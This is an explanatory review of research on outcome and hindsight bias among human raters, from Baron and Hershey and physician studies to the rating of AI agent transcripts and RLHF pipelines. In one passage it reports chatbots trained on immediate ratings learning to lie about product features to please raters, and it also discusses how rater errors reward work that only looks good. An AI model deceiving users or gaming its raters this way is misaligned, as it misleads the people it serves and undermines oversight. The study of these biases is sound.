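# Does domain expertise protect human raters from outcome bias in AI oversight?

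## What outcome bias is and how people rate AI work

Outcome bias is the tendency to give a known result more weight in judging a decision than it deserves as evidence. Psychologists measured it in the 1980s with medical cases and gambles. It matters for AI because people who score an AI system's work often know before reading it whether it succeeded.

Suppose two raters read the same transcript of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps. The agent is trying to fix a software bug. It reads four files, forms a guess about the cause, skips a check it could have run, and edits one function. The raters' copies are identical except for a line at the top with the test results. In the first rater's copy all tests passed, and in the second's two failed. Both raters score the agent's reasoning from 1 to 7. The first gives it a 6 and calls the guess well founded. The second gives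 it a 3 and points to the skipped check.

Developers and researchers often hire programmers, mathematicians or physicians for this kind of rating because they expect people who know the field to judge the work on its merits. It is much less clear how well that knowledge protects raters from being influenced by a known result.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is a separate error from outcome bias, though learning the result can trigger both. Once people know a result, hindsight bias makes them overestimate how predictable it was. The second rater shows hindsight bias if she thinks anyone could have seen the failure coming. She shows outcome bias if she accepts that the edit had a nine-in-ten chance of working but still marks the reasoning down because the edit failed.

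In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, the psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) described two ways a result can change how people evaluate a decision. First, the result can make what happened seem more probable, which changes the evaluation. Second, the result can change the evaluation directly, even when the probabilities are fixed and known. Both effects can occur at once in the same rater.

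*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the founding experiments on hindsight bias, which date from 1975. Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with an added last sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. Across all 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome raised the probability readers gave it by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group of English speakers, the estimated probability of a British victory was 33.8% without the report and 57.2% with it.

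The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant to readers. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. One set of readers who believed the British had won rated that detail 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Raters may likewise treat the skipped check in the agent's transcript as a minor detail if the run succeeded but as central if it failed.

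Fischhoff then asked a new group of students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who had not seen any outcome, it gained 8.7 points. Neither figure differs reliably from the original 10.8, so telling students to disregard the result did very little.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of this work and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two group means in units of standard deviation. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12.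 The size of hindsight bias in short written cases is therefore unsettled, but the evidence for outcome bias comes from separate experiments.

### The experiments on outcome bias

A bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the decision maker knew things that the judge does not. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey gave their participants everything the decision maker had known, including the odds.

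In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. One case described a man of 55 with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who had the operation died from it. His physician decided to operate, and the man lived in one version of the case and died in another. Participants were instructed to evaluate the thinking behind the decision, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

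Across all matched pairs, the gap was 0.70 points. It would probably have been larger if each student had rated only one version. Students gave equal ratings in 46% of pairs, and many explained that they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no but still showed the bias, and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successes higher, one by 1.43 points.

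A later experiment in the same paper found outcome bias even in gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the result gives no information about the quality of the choice. This addresses the objection that students in the medical cases suspected the physician of knowing more than the case described. Participants rated winning gambles about 10 points higher than losing ones on a scale from −30 to 30. They also gave more credit for turning down a gamble when it would have lost.

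Baron and Hershey offered several explanations for outcome bias. One is that judging decisions by their results is useful in ordinary life, and people may carry the habit into cases where it does not apply. Another is that a result draws attention to the arguments consistent with it, so a death on the operating table makes the 8% risk seem more important. Their data supported this second explanation in only some cases, so it is at best a partial one.

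Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, a much larger sample than the earlier twenty students. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Each person saw only one version, which is closer to how a rater sees a piece of work. When the physician made the choice, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). When the patient made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). The effect is large, but the study covers a single scenario and is the only replication listed in FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

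The participants' views were quite different from those of the students in 1988. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether one should take the outcome into account, participants leaned heavily towards yes, with group averages between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5. The gap in ratings therefore matched what most of them believed, and a reminder to be fair would have done little to close it. Only 44 people thought the outcome should not count. They too rated the decision higher after a success, 1.71 against 0.96 (d = 0.64), though with so few people the true effect size could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1.

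Neither study included a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so the data can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them, though the gap is real.

### Measuring the outcome effect

The gap itself needs a name that does not prejudge whether it is a mistake. The outcome effect is the mean rating of work with a good reported result minus the mean rating of the identical work with a bad one:

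outcome effect = mean rating (good result) − mean rating (bad result)

Outcome bias occurs when knowing the result of a decision changes a person's rating of it by more than the result justifies as evidence. The result of a roulette bet is no evidence of whether the bet was wise, so any effect it has on the rating is bias. When someone rates an AI agent's transcript, a failed test may expose a flaw they overlooked, so some of its effect on the rating can be legitimate.

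The outcome effect has nothing to do with how harsh a rater is overall. Three invented raters, scoring the same work from 1 to 7, make the point:

| Rater | Reported success | Reported failure | Average | Outcome effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, swayed by results | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Harsh, swayed by results | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Harsh, steady | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

A manager who looks only at average scores would worry about the lenient rater and see no difference between the two harsh ones. Subtracting each rater's average is a common way to correct for harshness, but it doesn't change the effect of outcomes on the scores.

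For the same reason, the 6 and the 3 in the opening example do not prove anything about the two people who gave them, since the second rater may simply be strict. To find an outcome effect, researchers have to either assign the reported result at random across many raters or show the same rater both versions, with enough other work in between that memory of the first does not affect the second rating.

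### What human ratings are for

Much of the training of current AI systems is based on human judgments. In a preference comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers can train a second model to predict these choices, then train the AI system to produce answers that this model scores highly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that such methods depend on accurate raters, because when raters err, training can reward answers that only look good.

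Other raters do process rating, meaning they judge the reasoning separately from the final result. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), labelers marked each step of a mathematical solution as positive, negative or neutral. Outcome bias threatens process rating most directly, because its purpose is to learn something that the final result does not reveal.

Experts grade AI work to build tests and to check automatic graders. Mathematicians, most of them with advanced graduate training, graded solutions for *Hard2Verify* (2025) as part of an effort that took more than 500 hours. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) used an AI judge, a language model that scores other models' output, and had three professionals with computing degrees check its verdicts on 946 pieces of work by coding agents.

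AI work is hardest to rate when people cannot fully check it unaided. Methods for supervising AI systems in that situation are called scalable oversight, or amplified oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the aim as getting human feedback as good as that of a person who understood all the system's reasons for its output. Proposed methods include using AI critics to point out flaws and having AI systems debate each other. These methods are still mostly at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production.

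In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. The pooled answer of three unassisted raters was right 62.5% of the time. Raters who find the work that hard to assess have good reason to rely on a reported result if they can see one.

### How results reach the rater

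AI work often comes with an outcome, which in programming is whether the code passes its tests. *AgentLens* (2026) traces the habit of judging coding agents by this result to SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs that made pass or fail the standard measure. It also observes that collections of agent transcripts mostly filter or sort runs by outcome.

The result can even determine which question the rater answers. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) labelled more than 3,000 runs by coding agents. For a failed run, they traced back from the failing test to the earliest decision that caused the failure. For a run that passed, they marked steps that were redundant or that the agent later reversed. This is a sensible way to debug, but it has no obvious category for a reckless edit that happened to pass the tests. Independent annotators agreed well on the critical errors (a kappa of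 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they all knew how the runs had ended, so their agreement cannot rule out a shared bias.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covers only failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, three experts named the agent most responsible and the step where it made the decisive error, defined as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. A successful run therefore cannot contain a decisive error, however poor its steps. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

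Other studies show raters the result as a reference answer. The labeling tool for *GRACE* (2026), a test of whether models reason faithfully from a text, highlights the correct answer beside the reasoning that the annotator must judge. The graders for *Hard2Verify* had the official solutions, and those for *SWE-Cycle* had the correct repair and the execution logs. *Let's Verify Step by Step* gave its labelers the correct final answer, which could clear up their own misunderstandings, but no worked solution, because that might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem.

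The correct answer can influence raters even when it is hidden from them. *SearchAuditor* (2026) studied agents that search for information. Their failed runs averaged 73 messages, too long for annotators to read without guidance, so a language model that had the correct answer first read each run and proposed where the error might be. The annotators could move or reject any proposal, but they started from suggestions informed by the answer.

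Raters can also learn the outcome in two ways that need no special tool. A training log may include the final reward, which is the number the training process assigned to the run. An incident report also reveals that the outcome was bad, because it is written only when something went wrong. Baron and Hershey made a similar point when they remarked that nobody sets up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well.

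There are decent reasons for most of these choices, and when a rater should use the result is a separate question. But these choices mean that many raters never see the work as it looked before anyone knew the outcome.

### Two kinds of expertise

"Expert rater" can mean someone with domain expertise or someone with evaluation expertise. Domain expertise is knowledge and practice in the field the work belongs to, such as medicine or programming. Evaluation expertise is training and practice in judging other people's work, which accident investigators and forensic assessors have. A person can have either without the other. For example, an experienced surgeon may never have had to judge a colleague's decision while setting aside what happened to the patient.

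Recruitment for AI rating leans towards the first kind. *SWE-Cycle* describes its annotators by their degrees and years of Python experience. *Hard2Verify* added some of the second kind with a pilot in which the organizers and graders reviewed sample gradings together, but this trained the graders to apply the instructions consistently with the official solution in front of them. A programmer's knowledge should help her see that the agent skipped a check, but it is less obvious that it helps her give the skipped check the same weight whether the tests passed or failed.

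## When a rater should take the result into account

A programmer rating the work is sometimes right to give the skipped check more weight after a failed test than after a passed one. Careless edits break tests more often than careful ones do, so a failed test is some reason to suspect carelessness. How strong a reason depends on how much of the work the rater can see and how much luck affected the result.

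Baron and Hershey accepted that a result can be fair evidence when the decision maker knew more than the person judging. If a rater sees only an agent's final edit, a failed test makes it more likely that the agent never ran the code. If the transcript lists every command, the rater can check directly whether the agent ran it.

According to Sanchirico's *Finding Error* (2003), it is rational to use a result when judging what someone else knew or should have known if that person may have been in a position to know the odds and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. AI agents often meet both conditions, because they may have read files that the rater never opens, and their written reasoning can leave out what led to an edit.

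Judges have disagreed about the same point. In the American case *Sherrod v. Berry*, which Wittlin (2016) discusses in *Hindsight Evidence*, a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat, and a search found no weapon. Most of the appeals judges held that the absence of a weapon was irrelevant, because the officer could not have known about it. The dissenters thought it could help a jury work out how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. Wittlin treats a result as relevant to establishing the facts surrounding a decision, but not to judging the decision given those facts. In the same way, a rater can learn from a failed test that an edit mishandles empty files. But once she knows everything the agent knew, the failure doesn't help her decide whether skipping the check was reasonable.

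### How far a result should move a rater

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the size of the fair adjustment. Call work sound if a competent person would approve of it given the information available at the time. The rule is then:

odds that the work is sound, after the result = odds before × (chance of this result if sound ÷ chance of this result if unsound)

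Suppose sound work succeeds 90% of the time and unsound work 60%. A rater has read the work and is 70% sure it is sound, which is odds of 7 to 3. Unsound work is four times as likely to fail as sound work (40% against 10%), so a failure divides her odds by four, to 7 to 12, or about 37%. Sound work is 1.5 times as likely to succeed, so a success raises her odds to 7 to 2, or about 78%. The failure changes her estimate much more than the success does because unsound work usually succeeds too.

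An expert who reads the same work understands more of it and is 95% sure that it is sound (odds of 19 to 1). A failure should lower her confidence only to about 83% (19 to 4), and a success should raise it to about 97%.

| Rater | Before the result | After a failure | After a success | Fair difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 70% | 37% | 78% | 41 points |
| Expert | 95% | 83% | 97% | 14 points |

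Now suppose both raters use a scale from 1 (certainly unsound) to 7 (certainly sound) and set their ratings in proportion to their confidence. The fair outcome effect is about 2.5 points for the layperson and 0.8 for the expert. If a study found an effect of 2.5 points in both groups, the laypeople would have reacted about as much as they should, while roughly two thirds of the experts' effect would be bias. Equal effects would therefore indicate more bias among the experts.

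This comparison assumes that the expert's confidence is justified and that the result is equally informative to both raters. If experts who say they are 95% sure are right only 70% of the time, they should revise their opinion as much as the layperson does. The result may also be more informative to an expert, who may know that sound code almost never fails a particular test. If sound code fails it only 1% of the time and unsound code 40% of the time, a failure should lower her confidence that the code is sound from 95% to about 32%. Her outcome effect should then be larger than the layperson's. A fair comparison therefore needs both groups' opinions of the work before they learned the result, and an estimate of how informative they thought the result was.

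When a result is equally likely for sound and unsound work, as with a bet on a fair roulette wheel, the multiplier is 1 and raters should not change their judgment. Wittlin considers a less obvious example, a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on a day that stays dry. If the weather behaved in a way that no meteorologist could have understood at the time, a good forecaster was no more likely to be right than a bad one, so the miss is not evidence against this forecaster. If nobody knows why the day stayed dry, the miss may count slightly against the forecaster.

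People can also react too little. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, compared people's judgments of an auditor's negligence after a bad result with the judgments Bayes' rule would give from their own prior beliefs. People overreacted when the correct probability of negligence was fairly low and underreacted when it was fairly high. If raters of AI work behave the same way, the confident expert is more likely to overreact than the layperson, because after a failure she should put the chance that the work is unsound at only 17%, while the layperson should put it at 63%.

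### Whether the classic experiments show a mistake

Some philosophers doubt that the experiments on hindsight revealed an error. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), argues that people who learn that something happened should often become more confident that the earlier evidence pointed to it. One reason is that the people involved probably had evidence that outsiders lack. The other is that even someone who has all the evidence may be unsure what it supports, and learning what happened can help her judge.

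Hedden describes a person analyzing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version of the formula gives someone exposed to the chemical a 0.999 probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. She thinks the two versions are equally likely to be right. If she then learns that an exposed person developed the cancer, she should become almost certain that the first version was correct, and therefore that her original data supported the higher probability.

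Hedden considers the objection that a perfect reasoner would already know what the data meant. He replies that even a perfect reasoner should not be certain of having made no mistake, and that for everyone else the adjustment is a sensible response to their own limits. He accepts that people can adjust too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem, but warns that trying to remove the effect, including by blinding, may make judgments less accurate.

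This argument seriously challenges some readings of Fischhoff's experiments, because his students read a short passage about an unfamiliar war and could reasonably have been unsure which side it favored. It is much weaker against the experiments on outcome bias, because Baron and Hershey stated the odds and left little to work out about the risk. Someone might still suspect that the physician knew more, but in the 1988 cases where the patient made the decision, participants still rated decisions that succeeded 0.48 points higher than those that failed.

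Gerken (2024) defends the psychologists more generally in *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*. He restates Hedden's main ideas as two principles and argues that researchers often already recognize them, use them in their explanations and design studies around them. He thinks there is ample evidence for both biases. The 1988 paper supports him, since it explains why a result can be fair evidence before describing how the experiments rule that out. PhilArchive's list of works citing Hedden showed no direct reply to Gerken as of June 2025.

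Psychologists had a similar argument in the 1990s. In 1992 Hershey and Baron criticized other research for failing to establish that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, answered that their criticism rested on a logical error, and that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether they are wrong to do so. That is a reasonable way to study people, but anyone deciding what to show raters needs to know whether judging by outcomes is a mistake.

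Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tried to settle this by experiment, with 2,043 participants across ten studies. In one case, a farmer houses her workers near a river and spends the year's flood-protection money on their kitchens. Participants who read that a flood killed three people thought a flood had been more probable, and blamed her more, than those who read that the river stayed low. When participants saw both endings, the effect was much smaller. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the effect is a bias, because people mostly abandon it once they can consider whether the ending should matter. They make an exception for judgments of how much punishment someone deserves.

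Their conclusion is plausible, but other factors could affect the comparison. People who see both versions may repeat their first answer to be consistent, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did. Seeing two endings to the same story also suggests that the same facts could have led to either, and so that chance played a role. And most participants in the 2023 replication by Aiyer and colleagues thought outcomes should count. The case for calling the effect a mistake is therefore strongest where the experimenters stated the odds. Of the remedies Kneer and Skoczeń tried, having an expert give the prior probability of harm worked best.

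### The case for showing raters the consequences

Some AI researchers want raters to see more results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on human ratings. A person who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that guess. Training may then reward a system for making people too optimistic.

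Hindsight simulation is a proposed remedy in which a language model simulates what happens after a user acts on the advice, and the rater sees the simulated outcome before giving a rating. The simulation can leave out the original conversation, so the system being trained gains nothing by describing a product too favorably.

The main test used a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products, including some features hidden from the customer. Liang and colleagues trained one version on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. During training, a larger language model gave the ratings in place of humans. Some chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to lie, for example by claiming that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not.

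Two hundred people then shopped with one chatbot or the other. They rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements, and buyers could return the item. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and positive for a suitable purchase, up to 1 for the cheapest suitable item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
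| Satisfaction before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before seeing the result, customers were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, although one was giving much worse advice. This is good evidence that raters who cannot foresee consequences should see them. But luck had very little effect on the results. Whether a television had 8K resolution was a fixed fact available to the chatbot, so a bad purchase often exposed a false claim. The experiment did not test how people rate honest, careful advice that turns out badly by chance.

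Raters can reasonably use hindsight when the question is "How well did this answer serve the user?", because the consequences are part of what they are judging. Luck affects individual ratings of this kind, but much of it averages out over thousands of cases. The case against relying on results is much stronger in process rating, where the question is "Was this a reasonable step, given what the agent knew?" Averaging doesn't solve the problem there, because raters who rely on results will usually give a good rating to a reckless shortcut that usually passes its tests.

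### A test for pipeline designers

Someone designing a rating pipeline can decide how to treat the result by asking three questions:

1. **What is being rated?** If it is the effect on the user, raters need the result or a good simulation of it. If it is the reasoning, the next two questions decide how much the result can fairly add.
2. **What can the rater see?** A result is useful evidence when the transcript is incomplete or too difficult for the rater to check. It is usually better to supply the missing files or logs first, since they show what the agent knew.
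3. **How much chance lies between the work and the result?** With AI agents, designers can often measure this by restarting a run many times from just after the step in question. If 18 of 20 restarts succeed, the one failure the rater would have seen was mostly bad luck. If only two succeed, it was a fair warning about the step, though the agent may have had no way of knowing.

A result biases a rating when it changes the rating by more than the answers to these questions can justify. The risk is greatest when raters are judging reasoning, they can already see everything relevant, and the result depended largely on chance. Suppose many raters scored the bug-fixing transcript from the opening example, and those who saw a failure gave it three points less on average. With the success rates assumed above, even raters who were only 70% sure of the work could justify a gap of only about 2.5 points,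 and experts who were rightly 95% sure could justify less than one point.

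## How physicians judge care once they know how the patient fared

Physicians are a good group for testing whether expertise protects against outcome bias, because judging colleagues is part of their work. Hospital staff review difficult cases in morbidity and mortality meetings, and courts ask physicians whether a colleague's care was good enough. These reviewers usually know what happened to the patient before they read what the colleague did.

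### Anesthesiologists and emergency physicians

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient was injured under anesthesia. For each case, they wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets and did not tell the reviewers the study's purpose. Each reviewer rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, based on their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

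In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers rated the care worse when the injury was permanent. Making a temporary injury permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and making a permanent injury temporary raised it by 28. Because ratings rose as well as fell, reviewers were probably not just put off by something odd in the invented endings.

All the patients were harmed, so this experiment compares bad outcomes with worse ones. Physicians could also reasonably infer something about the care from the outcome. A permanent brain injury, for example, might suggest that a patient went without oxygen for longer than the notes record. But the cases covered eight kinds of complication, and such inferences probably can't explain a difference of about 30 points across all of them.

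For *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments*, Gupta and colleagues (2011) sent emergency physicians an online survey of six cases in which the care ranged from poor to outstanding, and 587 completed it. Some physicians, chosen at random, saw no outcomes, forming a comparison group that Caplan's study and the classic experiments on outcome bias lacked. The rest saw a mixture of good and bad outcomes. Both groups rated the care in words, from poor to outstanding, and on a scale from 0 to 100.

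In every case, ratings were highest after a good outcome and lowest after a bad one. When the care was middling, the outcome shifted ratings by about one step, for instance from average to good. The shift was smaller when the care was clearly good or clearly bad. Gupta and colleagues found no evidence that a few susceptible physicians were responsible for most of the effect, so excluding the most susceptible ones would probably not have solved the problem.

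Good outcomes raised physicians' ratings of care by more than bad outcomes lowered them, relative to the ratings from the group that wasn't told the outcome.

### Four of the same cases in the Netherlands

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, gave four of Gupta's six cases to 191 Dutch physicians and got a different balance of results from Gupta's. The physicians had an average of 13.7 years of clinical experience. Most worked in emergency medicine, and the others were mainly general practitioners. Each physician rated all four cases and said whether the care was adequate. Each case came with a good outcome, a bad outcome or none, chosen at random.

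In the headache case, where the care was excellent, the ending made no reliable difference. It made a large difference in the other three:

| Case | Quality of care | Adequate, good ending | Adequate, no ending | Adequate, bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | Below average | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the abdominal case, a good outcome had little room to raise approval, but a bad one could lower it a lot. Approval was 40 points lower among physicians who read that the patient's appendix had perforated than among those who read no outcome. In the chest pain case, the bad outcome lowered approval by only 3 points, but a good outcome tripled it, from 8% to 24%. Part of this is arithmetic, since 8% can't fall very far. Each figure also comes from only about a third of the sample, and the 8% could be anywhere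 from 4% to 18%. Still, the pattern suggests that bad luck lowers ratings most when the work is decent, and good luck raises them most when the work is poor. An AI agent's reckless edit that happens to pass its tests is much like the chest pain case with a good outcome.

The drop from 84% to 44% may have been more than the outcome could justify. As a rough check, suppose those shares were one rater's confidence that the care was adequate. By Bayes' rule, the drop would be justified only if a perforated appendix were nearly seven times as likely after inadequate care as after adequate care. That is harder to believe because the physicians had just read a description of how their colleague treated the patient.

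The ending could still have taught physicians something about how worrying the symptoms were. In the abdominal case, those who read no ending put the chance of a bad outcome at 14.9%, while those who read about the perforation put it at 32.4%. The estimates were 32.1% without an ending and 43.5% with a bad one in the trauma case, and 49.2% and 62.2% in the chest pain case. Hindsight bias may explain some of the harsher ratings, though the study can't show how much.

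In the headache case, the estimates stayed between 6.6% and 8.0% regardless of the outcome. Plaum and colleagues suggest that all the physicians recognized the bad outcome as rare, which may have protected their ratings from outcome bias. But the headache case also had the best care, and with only one case of this kind, we can't tell whether the rarity of the complication or the quality of the care kept the estimates stable.

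Plaum and colleagues also report that years of clinical experience had no effect on the bias, and that Gupta and colleagues had found the same. The analysis they describe gives only limited support for this, because it treated experience as one of several factors that might predict a physician's rating, along with age, sex, specialty and the ending. It can show that more experienced physicians are no harsher than less experienced ones, but showing that endings influence both equally would require comparing the gap between good and bad endings at different levels of experience. Also, only 16 of the 191 physicians had three years of experience or less, while 129 had at least ten. It is safer to conclude that a group of mostly experienced physicians showed a large outcome effect.

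### Supervisors who commented on the reasoning

Most of the physicians in these studies were recruited for their medical knowledge, but those in the next experiment also had years of practice in assessing other physicians. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, recruited 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners at a medical center in Rotterdam. On average, the supervisors had been specialists for 19.5 years and supervisors for 7.9, and their department teaches them how to give useful feedback.

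Each supervisor read six invented cases in which a resident made a diagnosis when two were plausible. In one case, a patient is short of breath. The resident assumes it is pneumonia, prescribes antibiotics, and never considers or tests for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovers in one version of the case and gets worse from a clot in the other. The versions differ only in the last paragraph, so the resident's reasoning and omissions are the same in both. Every supervisor saw three good endings and three bad ones, in random order, without knowing the purpose of the study.

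The supervisors scored the resident from 1 to 10, wrote down what the resident had done well and what could be better, and then gave a second score without looking back at the first. Identical reasoning received 6.26 on average when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the average score was a pass only when the patient recovered. Van Sassen and colleagues add that most Dutch scores fall between 4 and 9, which makes a one-point difference more significant.

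Two physicians split the written comments into separate ideas and sorted them. About 97% of the ideas concerned the process rather than the outcome, which makes this study especially useful for thinking about process rating. The share was slightly higher after bad outcomes (98%) than after good ones (96%).

Supervisors made about 31% more critical points per case after a bad outcome than after a good one (2.35 versus 1.80), while the amount of praise hardly changed (2.28 versus 2.31). They responded to a bad outcome by finding more faults in the reasoning, not by writing about the harm to the patient. Someone who read only their comments might therefore never suspect that the outcome had influenced them. The level of detail would not reveal the influence either, because 88% of the critical points were specific and the outcome made no reliable difference to how specific the comments were.

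Writing the comments did not change the scores either. The gap between good and bad outcomes was practically the same in the second round of scoring as in the first. These supervisors commented almost entirely on the process, and the outcome effect was still a full point. Asking raters for such comments may therefore not keep results out of their ratings.

There are two reasons for some caution. The 97% depends on a generous definition, since the coders counted any comment that did not mention the outcome as process feedback. "You should have ruled out a clot" would count, even if the supervisor thought of it only after reading about the clot. The supervisors also gave their scores before they wrote anything, so they may have wanted to stick to them. The experiment does not show what would happen if raters analyzed the reasoning before scoring it, or if they wrote their comments before learning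 the outcome.

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder*, had earlier found a similar effect among 37 members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, physicians with a particular interest in diagnostic mistakes. Each read eight ambiguous cases and picked from a list the cognitive biases (systematic errors of thinking) they thought had affected the treating physician. Half the endings implied that the diagnosis was right and half that it was wrong.

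Participants reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They reported each bias 73% to 125% more often when the diagnosis seemed wrong. But they barely agreed on which biases were present, with agreement scores between 0.000 and 0.044, where 1 would mean complete agreement. This makes it hard to argue that the wrong diagnosis helped them notice real faults, because they should then have tended to notice the same ones.

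A checklist therefore does not guarantee a more objective review. It can give people who know about a failure more boxes to tick.

### Reading the same traces and scans again

Judging whether care was adequate is partly a matter of opinion. Reading a medical trace or scan seems closer to plain observation, so knowing the patient's outcome might affect it less. Several studies have tested this with obstetricians and radiologists.

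During labor, obstetricians can check a trace of the baby's heart rate for signs that the baby is short of oxygen. *Interpreting the fetal heart rate tracing* (1998) reports an experiment with ten real histories in which an obstetrician had to decide how and when to deliver the baby. The researchers made a second version of each history, with the same trace but the opposite outcome for the newborn. Thirty-six obstetricians each reviewed both versions of two histories, a month apart. When they believed that the baby had done badly, they were more likely to see evidence of oxygen shortage in the trace (P = 0.007) and to say that the treating obstetrician had made the wrong decision (P < 0.001).

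Reif, Schott and colleagues (2016), in *Does knowledge of fetal outcome influence the interpretation of intrapartum cardiotocography*, ran a larger study at seven university hospitals in five European countries. The 123 participants ranged from residents and midwives to heads of department. They classified 42 traces as normal, suspicious or pathologic, following a published guideline. Two months later, 93 of them read the same traces in a different order, this time also seeing the pH of the blood in the newborn's umbilical artery. A low pH is a sign that the baby was short of oxygen.

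For the babies with the lowest pH (7.05 or less), the share of "pathologic" readings rose from 44.7% to 67.5%, and recommendations to deliver immediately or quickly reverse the cause of the problem rose from 42.1% to 71.7%. For babies with a pH of 7.20 or more, the share of "pathologic" readings fell from 23.4% to 14.1%. No comparison group read the traces twice without the pH, but a general change in strictness would not have moved the readings in opposite directions. The guideline evidently left much room for interpretation, even though its categories were fixed.

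The results in this study were true, so the second readings matched the babies' actual condition more closely. That does not make them a fairer judgment of the delivery room staff, who had to act on the trace alone.

Radiologists face the same problem with interval cancers, cancers that appear between screening rounds in someone whose last scan seemed clear. Reviewers go back to that scan to decide whether a colleague missed something. In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (Hofvind et al., 2005), six radiologists with 9 to 34 years of experience reviewed the earlier scans of 231 such cancers in Norway. In individual review, they classed 19.9% of the interval cancers as missed when they read the scans blind, mixed with scans of healthy women and of other cancers, and 35.9% when they knew about the cancers.

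Discussion among the experts hardly helped. Radiologists who knew the result still classed 33.8% of the cancers as missed when they had to reach a consensus. Averaging or debate can remove errors that differ between reviewers, but these reviewers all knew the same result, which biased them in the same direction.

Ciatto, Catarzi and colleagues (2007), in *Interval breast cancers in screening*, revealed the information in stages. Six radiologists reviewed 100 scans, including 20 from women who later had an interval cancer. On average, they called 24% of those 20 scans screening errors when they read them blind, 33% when they had partial information and 42% when they had all of it. The blind reading always came first, so familiarity with the scans could explain some of the increase.

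Some of what reviewers find in hindsight is real, because someone who knows where a tumor later grew can look harder at the right place. *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast Carcinoma* (Harvey et al., 1993) covered 73 patients. Blinded reviewers saw signs of cancer on the earlier scans of 30 of them. Reviewers who had the later scan beside them saw signs in 25 of the remaining 43. Most of these additional signs were only asymmetric densities, areas where the tissue of the two breasts looked different. Harvey and colleagues concluded that a radiologist who had passed over such a sign had not necessarily made an error.

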